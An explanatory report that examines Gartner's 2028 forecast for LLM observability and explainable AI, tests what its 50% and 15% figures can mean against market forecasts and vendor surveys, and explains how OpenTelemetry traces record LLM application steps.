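# Gartner's 2028 forecast for LLM observability and explainable AI

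## What Gartner predicted and the terms it used

A large language model (LLM) is trained on text and produces an answer piece by piece from a written prompt. Companies put LLMs inside chatbots, search tools and customer-service software, and then need to check whether the answers are good. Two fields deal with this. LLM observability means recording and measuring what an LLM application does in use, including its answer quality, speed and cost. Explainable AI (XAI) covers methods that explain to a given audience how a model works or why it gave a particular output.

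On 30 March 2026 the research firm Gartner (2026) predicted that the growing importance of explainable AI (XAI) would push investment in LLM observability "to 50% of GenAI deployments" by 2028, from 15% at the time of writing. A GenAI deployment would ordinarily mean a real-world application of generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, but the public release does not define the term. It also does not give a method, a sample or a source for the 15%. Turner, in *Observability Investment to Hit 50% of GenAI Deployments by 2028*, took the figure as a share of spending, but it could equally be a share of applications.

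Pankaj Prasad, a senior principal analyst at Gartner, speaks for the forecast. His audience is infrastructure and operations leaders, the managers who keep a company's computer systems running, and the release ends by advertising Gartner's conferences for them. It also refers clients to a paid report, "Predicts: AI will unlock Observability at Scale". The observability vendor groundcover offers copies on a page titled *Your stack scaled. Your observability didn't*, which dates the report to 15 January 2026 and lists five authors, including Prasad. If the 15% figure comes from that report, "today" in the March release means mid-January at the latest. The page also carries Gartner's standard disclaimer that its research publications consist of opinions and "should not be construed as statements of fact".

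Gartner sells advice about technology and management. Gartner's *2025 Annual Report* puts its revenue at $6.5 billion. Of that, $5.07 billion came from its Insights division, which sells research and access to analysts, mostly on multi-year contracts. Conferences brought in $645 million and consulting $552 million. About 13,300 enterprises held Insights contracts at the end of 2025. They include both technology buyers and sellers, and Gartner said the sellers accounted for slightly under a quarter of its contract value in 2024.

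On 12 May 2026, Gartner (2026) published a second forecast from the same paid report, predicting that 40% of organizations deploying AI would have dedicated AI observability tools by 2028. This figure is a share of organizations and covers all kinds of AI, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the March forecast.

### What ordinary monitoring records

Observability is older than language models. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer* describes it as the ability to understand a system from the outside, by asking questions about it without knowing its inner workings. This requires the software to send out data about itself, called telemetry, mainly as logs, metrics and traces. A log is a message with a time stamp. A metric is a number aggregated over a period, such as the share of requests that ended in an error. A trace records one request from start to finish, and each step within it is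 a span. When a customer opens a page in a web shop, the request may pass through a gateway, a backend service and a database. The trace then contains a span for each of them, with its timing and details such as the address the customer asked for.

OpenTelemetry is an open standard and a set of free tools for producing and collecting this data, with naming rules for LLM calls. It does not store or display the data, so a company sends the telemetry to a product of its choice and can change products later without rebuilding its applications.

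Engineers have long known that software can run and still do the wrong thing. OpenTelemetry gives the example of a shop whose system is up 100% of the time but does not always put black shoes in the cart when a customer clicks on them. That system is unreliable, but the fault is fairly easy to catch because a programmer can write an exact test for whether the cart contains the right shoes.

### Answers that are fast, error-free and wrong

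Suppose the same shop adds an assistant built on an LLM, and a customer asks whether she can still return shoes after 45 days. In a step called retrieval, the application searches the shop's documents, finds the returns policy and puts the relevant passage in the prompt so that the model can answer from it. The policy allows 30 days, but the model replies in a polite, grammatical sentence that she has 60.

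The trace of this request has one span for the search and one for the model call, both quick. The server returned status 200, the web's code for success, and the request cost a fraction of a cent. Someone monitoring speed, errors and cost would not notice that the customer received a false answer, which she may act on.

A hallucination is a statement by a model that is false or that its sources do not support. Groundedness is narrower and measures only how well the documents the model received support its answer. The reply about 60 days is a hallucination and is poorly grounded. If the shop had left an outdated policy in its files, though, an answer could be fully grounded and still wrong.

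Researchers who write about monitoring agree that standard metrics are not enough for LLMs. Sisodia (2026), in *AI Observability for Large Language Model Systems*, calls request times, error rates and processor load "necessary but insufficient". They are still necessary because the underlying systems can fail too, sometimes in ways that standard health checks miss. For example, badly fragmented memory on a graphics chip can make a service drop occasional requests. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in LLM services, attributes the problem to how the usual tools measure success. Products such as Prometheus and Datadog count a request as successful if it returns status 200 within an acceptable time, and the field has no established convention for monitoring whether the content still makes sense. The catalogue also notes that web infrastructure treats each request as independent,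 whereas the earlier turns of a conversation are part of the model's input. A fault that garbles the stored conversation can therefore spoil later answers without causing any request to fail.

More ordinary testing may not help much. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) follows one agent system in production (an agent is an LLM application that takes several steps and uses tools to complete a task). The team had 4,286 tests, 827 governance checks and a 19-point preflight check, and all of them kept passing during most of the incidents in which the system failed without raising an alarm. The best single way to detect failures was to have a person look at the product as a user would. The team eventually made this a weekly half-hour session with no coding allowed, and it kept finding more problems than the automated checks did. This is one team's account of one system, so the proportions may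 differ elsewhere, but it gives reason to doubt that buying a dashboard would solve the problem.

LLM observability tries to close the gap by recording more data and then scoring it. *Mind the Metrics* (2025) lists prompts, outputs, any intermediate reasoning steps, timings, user feedback and the number of tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Specialized products such as LangSmith, Arize Phoenix and Langfuse collect much of this data. *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) objects that these products don't show whether an agent is still behaving reliably. An ordinary monitoring product shows that a call succeeded, and an LLM product shows that the model wrote 256 tokens, but the paper argues that someone has to read the logs one by one to judge the agent's reliability.

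That overstates the case a little, since several products now score answers as well as store them. The scores can come from a person or from an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's answers. An LLM judge can score far more answers than a person can, but it can also make mistakes of its own. *When Errors Become Narratives* describes a daily automated reviewer that caught a real fabrication in the system's output, found two bugs in itself, and on another occasion hallucinated a fault.

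Scores are more useful when a company tracks them over time, because they can help it detect drift, a change in a system's inputs or in the quality of its outputs. In the shop, drift might come from customers asking about a new product line or from a supplier updating the model. A company can also use the same scores as a release gate, a test that a new version must pass before it reaches users. Surveys would be needed to show how many companies do any of this, but *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) holds that few can reliably assess output quality in production beyond basic error rates and response times.

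### How Gartner divides the work

Gartner defines explainable AI (XAI) as a set of capabilities that describe a model's strengths and weaknesses, its likely behaviour and any biases it may have. XAI can show a specific audience how a model works, with the aim of making algorithmic decisions accurate, fair, accountable, stable and transparent. In the same release, Gartner describes LLM observability products as tools that monitor and analyse how LLMs behave and perform. They track response times as well as measures specific to LLMs, such as hallucinations, bias and token use. Their main users so far are developers, but Gartner expects a growing share of them to be operations staff and site reliability engineers, who keep services running.

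Prasad says XAI "provides visibility into why a model responded a certain way", while observability validates how the response came about and whether anyone can rely on it. In the shop, an engineer doing observability would look up which passage the search returned, which version of the model answered, and how many other customers were told "60 days" that week. An engineer doing XAI would ask why the model wrote 60. If the passage mentioned a 60-day warranty, she could delete that sentence, run the request again and see whether the answer changed. This is close to what IEEE's *Explainable AI* calls a counterfactual explanation, which identifies the smallest change to the input that would flip the result.

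Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what produced the output, whether or not the output was right. If the shop's engineer asks the model why it wrote 60, she will get a readable paragraph that may have no connection with the real cause.

Gartner's definition of XAI does not quite match Prasad's explanation of it. The definition covers a model's overall strengths, biases and likely behavior, while Prasad is talking about a single response. A supplier could meet the definition by writing one good document about the model, but that document would not help the engineer with the angry customer. She needs explanations of individual answers, which are also what matters for most of Gartner's later recommendations.

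### The argument and the four recommendations

Gartner expects the world market for generative AI models to pass $25 billion in 2026 and reach $75 billion by 2029. As use grows, so does the need to verify the models' output, and Prasad says "the trust requirement grows faster than the technology itself". He sees the priority in monitoring moving from speed and cost to factual accuracy, logical correctness and sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Without solid XAI and observability, he argues, companies will have to limit generative AI to low-risk, internal or noncritical tasks, where output is easy to check or mistakes hardly matter, and will get little return on their investment.

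This is a plausible description of how a cautious company behaves. A bank that cannot tell good answers from bad ones has good reason to keep the model away from loan decisions. A Gartner survey is consistent with this: only 22% of organizations had scaled AI across several business units or adopted an AI-first approach. But the 22% figure does not isolate a cause, and companies also hold back for other reasons, including cost, poor data and a lack of trained staff.

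Prasad also makes a stronger claim, that generative AI "cannot mature beyond controlled lab environments" without both XAI and observability. This is hard to reconcile with the forecast. If the 15% counts deployments, the other 85% were already in use without such investment. There are also other ways to earn trust, such as a programmer testing code that a model wrote or a lawyer reading a draft before it goes out. Prasad includes human review among the evaluation methods he wants, which makes his claim easier to defend but much less specific to the products that the forecast is about.

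Gartner draws four recommendations from the argument:

- **XAI tracing:** require it for every high-impact use, so that a record exists of the model's reasoning steps and the source data behind each output.
- **Multidimensional observability:** prefer platforms that monitor response time, drift, token use and cost, error rates and output quality together.
- **Continuous evaluation:** build accuracy and safety tests into the automated process that checks and releases new versions of software.
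- **Education:** teach legal, compliance and other key staff what explainability requires and how hard it is to put in place.

On 12 May, Gartner recommended mandatory monitoring policies for all AI models in production, with continuous tracking of fairness, drift and data quality, whereas the only mandate in its March release applies to high-impact uses.

"XAI tracing" is the least settled item on the list because it covers both the source data behind an answer and the model's reasoning steps, and the reasoning is much harder to trace. Keeping the source data is ordinary observability. The shop's trace, for example, can hold the returns policy exactly as the model received it. A company can also store whatever reasoning the model writes out, but that text explains the answer only to the extent that it is faithful to how the model produced it, and storing the text doesn't establish that.

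## Working out what the 50 percent counts

Gartner's sentence could mean that by 2028 half of all generative AI deployments will have some LLM observability, or that observability will account for half of what companies spend on those deployments.

Suppose a company runs 20 generative AI applications, spends $2 million a year on them and matches Gartner's percentages exactly. If the percentages are shares of applications, the company observes three now and will observe ten in 2028, whatever that costs. If they are shares of spending, it pays $300,000 a year for observability now and will pay $1 million in 2028, possibly all for a single application. Anyone who uses the forecast to justify a budget needs to know which Gartner meant.

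### The wording leaves both readings open

The 50% could be a share of spending, as "investments" suggests, or of the number of deployments, as the plural "deployments" suggests. The headline of the March release is no clearer. Gartner writes there that explainable AI will drive investments "to 50% for Secure GenAI Deployment", using the singular and not specifying what the 50% is a percentage of.

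Journalists had only this text to work from. Turner, of the news site DIGIT, reworded the forecast to say that spending on LLM observability "will account for 50% of GenAI deployments". The news site IT-Online printed Gartner's sentence almost unchanged, so it didn't favor either reading.

Gartner has published more on the subject since, but has not publicly explained what the 50% counts. Its May release does not repeat the figure. On 26 May 2026 Prasad and Padraig Byrne, Gartner's spokesperson for the May forecast, published a longer report on AI observability. The monitoring vendor Dynatrace distributes it, and the summary on Dynatrace's *Innovation Insight* page covers the control of agents, costs and evidence for compliance, but gives no percentages. The best remaining way to test what the sentence can mean is to compare it with Gartner's other numbers.

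### What half of the spending would come to

The dollar figures in the March release allow a rough check. Gartner forecasts that the market for generative AI models will triple in three years, from about $25 billion in 2026. At a steady rate, it would grow about 44 percent a year and reach about $52 billion in 2028. If observability spending equals half of that, it would be about $26 billion.

Siegfried and Crossley (2025), in *Magic Quadrant for Observability Platforms*, Gartner's comparison of the main vendors, expect the whole market for observability products to reach $14.2 billion by 2028. This market covers the monitoring of applications, services and infrastructure, from online shops to mainframes. They list LLM analysis as a common feature of these products, but not a required one. If the 50 percent counts spending, LLM observability alone would cost about 1.8 times as much as the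 entire observability market.

Turner's wording widens the gap further. If observability "accounts for" half of a total that also includes the models, it would have to cost as much as the models, or $52 billion.

The starting figure has a similar problem. Fifteen percent of $25 billion is $3.75 billion. Siegfried and Crossley give an average growth rate of 11.1% a year for the observability market. Working back from $14.2 billion at that rate puts the market at roughly $11.5 billion in 2026, so $3.75 billion of LLM observability would already be about a third of it. Yet in July 2025 the same analysts wrote that widespread deployment of AI workloads by Gartner's clients was "not yet upon us", though they expected it soon. It is hard to see how monitoring such workloads could have grown to a third of the market within a few months.

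### How much the test depends on its assumptions

Steady growth is the easiest assumption to drop. The $75 billion that Gartner expects for 2029 comes from Gartner's *Forecast Analysis* (2025), published in August 2025, which has the market growing from $14 billion in 2025. Drawing the curve from that starting point gives $49 billion in 2028 instead of $52 billion, so the result barely changes. Gartner has also revised its outlook several times since:

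| Date of Gartner's forecast | Spending on models in 2026 | Spending on models in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | $26.4 billion | $43.4 billion |
| May 2026 | $32.6 billion | $59.2 billion |
| July 2026 | $28.3 billion | not given |
| November 2026 | $28 billion | $51 billion |

The January and May figures come from forecasts of all AI spending that list "AI models" separately (Gartner, 2026; Gartner, 2026). For July, Gartner (2026) split generative AI models into foundation models and specialized ones, and the table adds the two. The November figures appeared on the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Gartner预测：2027年全球人工智能支出将突破4万亿美元* (2026). That latest forecast puts the 2027 market at almost exactly the size that steady growth gave for 2028. Half of $51 billion is $25.5 billion, so unless spending on models falls in 2028, the spending reading requires about $26 billion or more, even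 without extrapolating.

A second assumption is that the 50 percent applies to spending on models. That is a narrow base, since a deployment also needs software, computing capacity and people to build and run it. Gartner (2025) put all spending on generative AI at $644 billion in 2025, about 46 times its figure for models that year. Half of a total that size would exceed $300 billion, so counting only models makes the spending reading look more plausible than a broader base would.

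The spending reading would need a very small base, even if that base excluded whatever money is spent on models unrelated to applications a company would monitor, which could be much of the total. If LLM observability took a third of the $14.2 billion market in 2028, it would come to about $4.7 billion. That would be half of the base only if companies spent no more than $9.5 billion on models for their deployments. Buyers spent $11.4 billion on foundation models alone in 2025, according to Gartner's July figures.

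The $14.2 billion figure is also old. Siegfried and Crossley took it from a Gartner forecast from the second quarter of 2024, before most of the big monitoring vendors had much to sell for LLMs, so the market may well turn out larger. But even if it doubled to $28.4 billion, LLM observability would have to take more than nine-tenths of it, leaving very little for all other monitoring.

The weakest assumption is that companies buy LLM observability as an observability product. Siegfried and Crossley mention special-purpose vendors, and some of the work happens inside the platforms that developers use to build AI applications. In November, Gartner forecast that spending on those platforms would be $12 billion in 2027. Adding this to the $14.2 billion gives $26.2 billion, so LLM observability would have to account for all spending in both markets. The two figures are for years one apart, but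 their sum indicates the scale.

Companies also pay staff to read transcripts and check answers, and software market figures don't include those wages. If "investments" covers wages, the comparison with product markets is much weaker. It may cover them, since Prasad wants people to review answers. But the forecast would then be largely about staffing, and Gartner's release describes LLM observability as "solutions" and "tools" that teams use.

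Buyers' attitudes support the same conclusion. Siegfried and Crossley report that Gartner's clients now routinely ask about the cost of observability, and that some are willing to give up features or turn to open-source software to save money. Customers this concerned about cost are unlikely to spend a dollar on monitoring for every two they spend on models.

The 50% is therefore much more likely to be a share of deployments, which implies nothing about how large an observability budget should be. Gartner sets no minimum for an investment, so it is unclear whether an application counts if its developers store its prompts in a free tool. It is also unclear what counts as one deployment. A company that observes five of the ten applications it built is at 50%. If it also bought ten office assistants from software suppliers and observes none of them, counting those would put it at 25%. Survey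 evidence on the 15% starting figure depends heavily on choices like these.

### Two other Gartner forecasts for 2028

Gartner published two related forecasts in 2026, and both are about adoption, not spending. The first appeared in February in the *Market Guide for AI Evaluation and Observability Platforms* (2026), written for managers of software engineering teams. Comet, a vendor in the guide, quotes its prediction that 60% of software engineering teams will adopt such platforms by 2028, up from 18% in 2025. The second is the May forecast that 40% of organizations deploying AI will have dedicated AI observability tools.

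| Published | What Gartner counts | Starting figure | Target | Target date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2026 | Software engineering teams that adopt AI evaluation and observability platforms | 18% in 2025 | 60% | 2028 |
| 30 March 2026 | "GenAI deployments", with LLM observability investments | 15% in early 2026 | 50% | 2028 |
| 12 May 2026 | Organizations deploying AI that implement dedicated AI observability tools | None given | 40% | 2028 |

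These forecasts give some further support to the counting reading. If 18% of engineering teams had a suitable platform in 2025, it would be natural for about 15% of deployments to have observability a few months later. The February and March targets are also both three and a third times their starting figures. This could be a coincidence, or the analysts may have assumed the same rate of growth for two different units. Neither possibility would make much sense if the March figure were a share of spending.

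The three percentages still measure different things, so averaging them would be misleading, and none is a correction of another. The February forecast includes platforms that a team uses to test an application before release, so a team could adopt one and never observe the application in use. The percentage is also a share of all software engineering teams, and Comet's quotation doesn't limit it to those that build with AI. A company with 50 teams can add 50 to that count but only one to the May count of organizations.

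The May forecast covers every kind of AI, including older systems such as a bank's statistical model for spotting fraud. It also requires "dedicated" tools, which Gartner describes as assessing an AI system's behaviour, decisions and risks, as distinct from monitoring infrastructure and application health. A company that relies on a few LLM charts in its general monitoring product might fall outside the 40%, even if its chatbot would count as an observed deployment under the March forecast.

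### How 40% of organizations can observe 50% of deployments

The March and May forecasts can both be right, because the 40% of organizations that have the tools could run half of all deployments. Organizations differ in how many deployments they run, and the ones with the most have the best reason to buy observability tools.

Suppose 100 organizations all use generative AI. Forty have dedicated tools and run 10 deployments each, for a total of 400. The other 60 have no tools and run four each, for a total of 240. If the 40 organizations with tools observe 320 of their 400 deployments, they observe half of all 640, and both forecasts hold.

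The example works because the organizations with tools run two and a half times as many deployments as the others and observe 80% of them. Other combinations work too. Write *r* for the number of deployments at an average organization with tools, divided by the number at an average organization without them, and *c* for the share of their deployments that the organizations with tools observe. With 40% of organizations in the first group, and no observability in the second, the observed share of all deployments is

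0.4*cr* / (0.4*r* + 0.6).

Setting this to one half gives *r* = 3 / (4*c* − 2). If the organizations with tools observe everything they run, they need one and a half times as many deployments as the rest. If they observe 60%, they need seven and a half times as many. At 50% or below, no ratio is large enough, because these organizations would observe at most half of all deployments even if they ran every one.

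So the two forecasts can both come true only if companies that buy the tools use them widely, which is not certain. In March, Gartner advised requiring explainability tracing for high-impact uses, and a company might reasonably start observability with those uses too. If each of the 40 organizations observed only its four riskiest deployments out of ten, they would observe 160 out of 640, or 25%. That is half of what Gartner forecast in March, even though the May forecast would be right.

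Organizations without dedicated tools could make up part of the difference. If the other 60 used the LLM features of their ordinary monitoring products to observe 60 of their 240 deployments, the 40 with dedicated tools would need to observe only 260 of their 400, or 65%, for half of all deployments to be observed.

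## Checking the 15 percent starting figure against surveys

Gartner put LLM observability at 15% of generative AI deployments in early 2026. Surveys from 2025 and 2026 report figures from 8% to 89% for what sounds like the same thing. One survey's figure of 14% is close to Gartner's, but it is a share of respondents. None of the surveys counts deployments, so they can show whether 15% is plausible but can't confirm it.

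The 14% comes from Grafana Labs' *AI in observability in 2026* (2026). Grafana Labs sells dashboards and monitoring software, and it collected responses online and at trade events, including its own. IT Brief New Zealand gives the exact number of responses as 1,363. The lowest figure, 8%, comes from Dimensional Research's *The Landscape of Observability in 2026* (2025), sponsored by Elastic, a search and monitoring company. The highest figure comes from LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*. LangChain makes software for building agents and sells LangSmith, a product for observing them.

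New Relic, another monitoring company, runs a yearly survey with the market research firm Enterprise Technology Research (ETR). *Observability Forecast* (New Relic, 2025) gives the 2025 results, and Young (2026) summarizes the next round in *Announcing the 2026 Observability Forecast*. *AI Engineering & LLMs* comes from DataTalks.Club, an online community for people who work with data. The most recent survey is by the monitoring company Splunk, and Pogorelec (2026) reported its results in *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations*.

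| Survey | Date | Who answered | Question, or wording of the result | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grafana Labs | October 2025 to January 2026 | 1,363 engineers and technology leaders in 76 countries | Adoption of observability for LLM-based applications, one of seven "emerging areas" | 14% use it in production (5% a year earlier); 29% say it is not on their radar (42% a year earlier) |
| Dimensional Research, for Elastic | 2025 | 526 managers who choose or pay for observability tools, at companies with more than 500 employees | "Has your organization enabled LLM observability for internal Generative AI apps?" | 8% fully; 36% in process; 41% plan to; 9% have no plans; 6% have no such apps |
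| New Relic, with ETR | Published September 2025 | 1,700 IT and engineering staff and leaders in more than 20 countries | "Percentage of organizations deploying AI monitoring capabilities" | 54% (42% in 2024); 4% neither deploy it nor plan to |
| Young, for New Relic with ETR | Published September 2026 | 2,575 IT and engineering staff and leaders worldwide | Agents in production "with no monitoring in place whatsoever" | A quarter of organizations |
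| LangChain | 18 November to 2 December 2025 | 1,340 people who answered a public survey, 63% of them in technology | "Some form of observability" for agents | 89%; 62% have detailed tracing |
| DataTalks.Club | 2025–2026 | Number not given | "Do you use any tools to monitor AI/LLM systems in production?" | 41% do not monitor; 48% use custom monitoring; 10% use LangSmith; 10% use Evidently AI |
| Pogorelec, on Splunk's survey | Published October 2026 | 2,050 IT and engineering professionals in ten countries | Whether they can catch hallucinations and measure the quality of agents' output | 58% can reliably catch hallucinations; 56% cannot measure quality |

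### Any log, a full trace or a scored answer

LangChain asked the same people several questions, so its results show how much the adoption rate depends on what counts as observability. Among respondents who already had agents in production, 94% had some form of observability, 71.5% had full tracing of each step and tool call, and 44.8% ran online evaluations, which score an agent's work while real users are relying on it. Gartner's definition includes checking for hallucinations and bias, so the 44.8% matches it better than the 89% in LangChain's key findings.

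The 89% also includes agents that have no users yet, because it is a share of all respondents and only 57.3% of them had agents in production. If everyone answered both questions, about 82% of the people without an agent in production still reported having observability, presumably for something they were building. Those answers are little help in checking Gartner's figure for deployments.

Dimensional Research offered a much stricter option, "fully enabled". A company that observes nine of its ten generative AI applications would have to choose "in process" instead, along with companies that had barely started. Only 8% of respondents chose "fully enabled", but the two answers together account for 44%, which isn't far from the 54% that New Relic reported in the same year.

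Another possible threshold is whether the company uses a specialized product. In the DataTalks.Club survey, 48% had custom monitoring, 10% used LangSmith, and 10% used Evidently AI. Respondents could tick several answers, so between 10% and 20% used at least one of the two products. Counting only those users would give a result close to Gartner's 15%, while counting everyone who monitored in some way would give 59%.

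The DataTalks.Club numbers deserve little weight, however. The community gives no sample size, and the sample looks tiny. Ten plans for the coming year each have exactly 7% of the answers, which would be one person out of 14 or 15. The shares for the monitoring question fit a group of 29, so the 41% who don't monitor would be 12 people. Some of them may have had nothing to monitor, since 21% said they had no LLM system in production.

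Splunk's respondents judged their own abilities, which is a different kind of threshold. According to Pogorelec, 85% thought it important to see when a model invents an answer, and 58% said they could reliably catch it. Yet 56% had no way to measure the quality of their agents' output. If the same people answered both questions, at least 14% believed they could reliably catch hallucinations but could not measure quality. This is possible because an experienced engineer may recognize a false diagnosis on reading it, but the engineer doesn't know how many false diagnoses went unread, so "reliably" is probably generous. Many of these agents also work inside the IT department, finding the causes of outages, so the results may not carry over to customer service chatbots.

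### Monitoring AI and monitoring with AI

New Relic's 54% has a more basic problem, which is that "AI monitoring capabilities" could mean either tools that monitor AI applications or monitoring tools that use AI, for example to work out why a server failed. New Relic discusses both in the same chapter, titled "The rise of AI-Powered Observability." It opens the chapter with monitoring that AI has strengthened, but also explains that LLM applications often fail in ways that traditional monitoring does not reveal. Respondents may have had either meaning in mind.

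Dimensional Research asked about the two separately and found that 85% of respondents already used generative AI to help with observability, while only 8% had fully enabled observability for their own generative AI applications. If even some of New Relic's respondents were thinking of using AI to help with observability, the 54% would overstate how many organizations observe their LLMs.

New Relic's survey also hints that organizations could report "deploying" AI monitoring without doing much of it. Only 27% had what New Relic calls full-stack observability, which covers infrastructure, applications, security, logs and user experience, but twice as many said they were deploying AI monitoring. An organization could lack one of those five areas and still monitor its AI, but organizations with gaps in their ordinary monitoring seem unlikely to be checking their models' answers thoroughly.

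A survey of 500 technology professionals in the United States by the observability vendor groundcover (2026) found that AI workloads consume "up to half" of observability spending. This figure is the share of the monitoring budget that goes to AI. It is easy to confuse with the spending reading of Gartner's forecast, which concerns the share of the AI budget that goes to monitoring. A company could spend half of its monitoring budget on one expensive chatbot and leave nine other AI applications unobserved.

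New Relic's 2026 result is clearer about what is being monitored, since it concerns agents, but its percentages are ambiguous. Young says a quarter of organizations either have not deployed agentic AI or do not plan to monitor it. Within the remaining 75%, Young writes, "a full quarter of organizations" run agents in production without monitoring. If that means a quarter of all organizations, at most 50% monitor their agents. If it means a quarter of the 75%, then 19% of all organizations run agents without monitoring and at most 56% monitor them. Both figures are upper limits because they may include organizations that only plan to monitor.

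### People who build agents and people who run servers

The LangChain and New Relic results on agents are fairly comparable, since both cover organizations with agents in production and count any monitoring at all. In LangChain's survey, 6% of these organizations had no monitoring. Young's figures imply about a third in New Relic's, or a quarter on the alternative reading. New Relic's survey is the later one, so a general rise in monitoring cannot explain why more of its respondents lack it.

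The most likely explanation is who answered the survey. LangChain opened it to anyone, and people who build agents with its software had the most reason to fill it in. Many respondents said the agents they used every day were ones they had built with LangChain or its sister product LangGraph. Almost half worked at companies with fewer than 100 people. At that size, the developer who builds an agent may also have to fix it at night, and will want a trace to help find the problem.

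Grafana Labs surveyed a different group, people who work in observability, and recruited them partly through cloud computing conferences such as AWS re:Invent and KubeCon. They know what their own monitoring systems cover but may not know that a product team at their company sends its traces to LangSmith. Confusion over who is responsible seems common. In Splunk's survey, Pogorelec reports, 38% said their organization had not decided who owns a misbehaving agent. Surveys of operations staff therefore probably miss some LLM observability, while a survey of agent builders overstates how common it is among companies overall.

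The surveys also differ in company size and region. Dimensional Research excluded companies with 500 or fewer employees, and 77% of its respondents were in the Americas. In New Relic's 2025 survey, more than half of the organizations had annual revenue below $250 million, and 24% of respondents were in the United States. Large companies have more money for monitoring, but they also have more applications to monitor, which makes "fully enabled" harder to reach.

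All the sponsors except DataTalks.Club sell observability tools, but this does not show whether their figures are too high or too low, because a vendor can profit from either. If nearly everyone observes their agents, a vendor can tell the remaining buyers that they are falling behind, and LangChain calls observability "table stakes". A vendor can also present a low figure as a dangerous gap to fill, and Young describes unmonitored agents as live systems "that nobody is watching right now".

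Looking at how much a sponsor discloses is more useful. Dimensional Research printed its question with all five answers, so readers can see that the 8% and 44% figures come from the same chart. Grafana Labs went further by calling its LLM figure "probably the least reliable statistic from this year's survey", because companies were building LLM applications so quickly that answers from October could be out of date by spring.

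### From organizations to deployments

Gartner's 15% most likely describes deployments, so the survey figures, which count respondents, need two adjustments. The first is to exclude respondents who have nothing to observe. Grafana Labs' 14% is a share of all respondents, including those without an LLM application. Without the 29% who said that LLM observability was not on their radar, the share rises to about 20%. Many of the others may have had nothing in production either. In Grafana Labs' later survey of 300 IT decision-makers, *The State of Observability, 2026* (2026), only 47% said that AI was running in production somewhere in their environment or was core to their strategy. If the same share applied to the earlier respondents, the 14% would be about 30% of those with AI in production. This figure is rough, since the two groups differ and the 47% may include AI inside monitoring tools.

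Grafana Labs' 14% is close to Gartner's 15% partly by coincidence. Grafana Labs' figure would be noticeably higher than Gartner's if both covered only organizations that run LLM applications.

The second step is to allow for organizations that observe only some of their applications. Dimensional Research's data are the best suited to this because they separate full from partial coverage, and because only 6% of respondents had no internal applications. Suppose that the other 94% all run the same number of applications, that the "fully enabled" organizations observe all of theirs, and that those "in process" observe a share *p*. Organizations that have not started observe none. The observed share of all applications is then

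(8 + 36*p*) / 94.

| Share of their applications that "in process" organizations observe | Observed share of all applications |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| One in six | 15% |
| Half | 28% |
| All | 47% |

Gartner's 15% fits the survey data if organizations still setting up LLM observability had covered about one in six of their applications. That seems reasonable, since they had perhaps started with a single important chatbot. But half would also be a reasonable guess, because nobody asked them what share they had covered.

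Two of the assumptions probably err in opposite directions. Organizations with observability may run more applications than the rest, which would raise the share of applications that are observed. But Dimensional Research asked only about applications that companies had developed themselves. If companies had one bought, unobserved application for every one built in-house, the 28% in the table would fall to 14%.

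The number of applications is changing as well. Grafana Labs cites a separate Gartner forecast that 40% of enterprise applications will include AI agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5% the year before. Growth like that can lower the observed share of deployments even as more companies adopt observability. For example, a company that observes one of its two applications, and a year later observes three of ten, has tripled the number it observes, but the share has fallen from 50% to 30%. The rise from 5% to 14% in Grafana Labs' survey is therefore decent evidence that more organizations were observing LLMs in production, but it doesn't establish that a larger share of LLM applications was being observed.

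Gartner's 15% is a defensible estimate if a deployment counts as observed only when the company traces and scores its answers. It is probably too low if storing prompts in a log is enough to count. A company that wants to compare itself with the figure could list its generative AI applications, including the ones it bought, and count how many meet each definition.

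## Recording what an LLM application did

Suppose a bank uses an LLM assistant to handle 100,000 small-loan requests a month. For each request, the assistant looks up the bank's lending rules, fetches the applicant's income, recommends acceptance or refusal, and drafts the reasons. In June, an applicant complains about a refusal from April. The bank needs a record of what the assistant did in April, because running the request again may not show what went wrong. The model can answer differently, and the rules may have changed since.

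### How an application produces a trace

Developers first instrument the application by adding code that reports each step as it happens. Agent frameworks, the libraries that manage model calls and tool use, now include much of this code. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, which analyzed LLM telemetry from more than a thousand of the monitoring company's customers, found that almost 18% of organizations used such a framework at the beginning of 2026, up from just over 9% a year earlier. Frameworks save work, but they can also add retries and extra steps that the developer didn't write and may not know about.

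Some frameworks send telemetry themselves. For others, developers can add a wrapper, a library that intercepts and reports the calls. In the talk *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*, Datadog engineer Groves (2026) warns that adding a wrapper to a framework that already reports its own calls can produce every span twice.

When a loan request arrives, the application opens a first span and gives the trace an identifier. Each later step opens its own span, which carries the trace's identifier and the identifier of its parent, the span that started it. The application closes the span when the step ends, so each span has a start and end time. Software can use the parent identifiers to arrange the spans as a tree. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows such a tree for a coding assistant, with a span for the whole task at the top and a span below it for each model call and tool call. If the assistant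 takes 45 seconds to answer a simple question, a developer can see from the tree whether the model, a slow tool or a series of retries took up the time.

If a step runs on a different server, the application has to pass the trace's identifier along with the request. Otherwise the other server will start a new trace, and the engineer will find two traces with nothing to link them.

The application sends its finished spans to a database, often through a collector, a program that can filter, rename or drop them. Engineers can look up one trace or search all of them for something specific, such as every refusal in April. The bank would want its loan application number on every span, so that it can find the trace behind a complaint. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reported in June that OpenTelemetry had approved a way to attach such a detail once and have it copied to every span in the request,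 though the libraries for each programming language still had to add this feature.

### What each span should hold

OpenTelemetry's naming rules, called semantic conventions, specify a field for most of what the bank needs and whether a library must fill it in. The requirements below come from OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*.

| What to record | Where | OpenTelemetry's requirement |
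|---|---|---|
| Model the application asked for | Model call | Required if available |
| Model that answered | Model call | Recommended |
| Version of the prompt | Model call | No field |
| Full prompt and output | Model call | Optional, off by default |
| Tokens read and written | Model call | Recommended |
| Search query and retrieved documents | Retrieval | Optional, off by default |
| Name of the tool | Tool call | Recommended |
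| What the tool received and returned | Tool call | Optional, off by default |
| Start and end time | Every span | Part of every span |
| Type of error | Every span | Required if the step failed |

The record has separate fields for the model requested and the model that answered, because a supplier may answer a request for "gpt-4" with a version such as "gpt-4-0613". Without the second field, a bank could not connect a change in its refusals with a change of version. Companies also use several models at once, and more than 70% of the organizations in Datadog's data used three or more.

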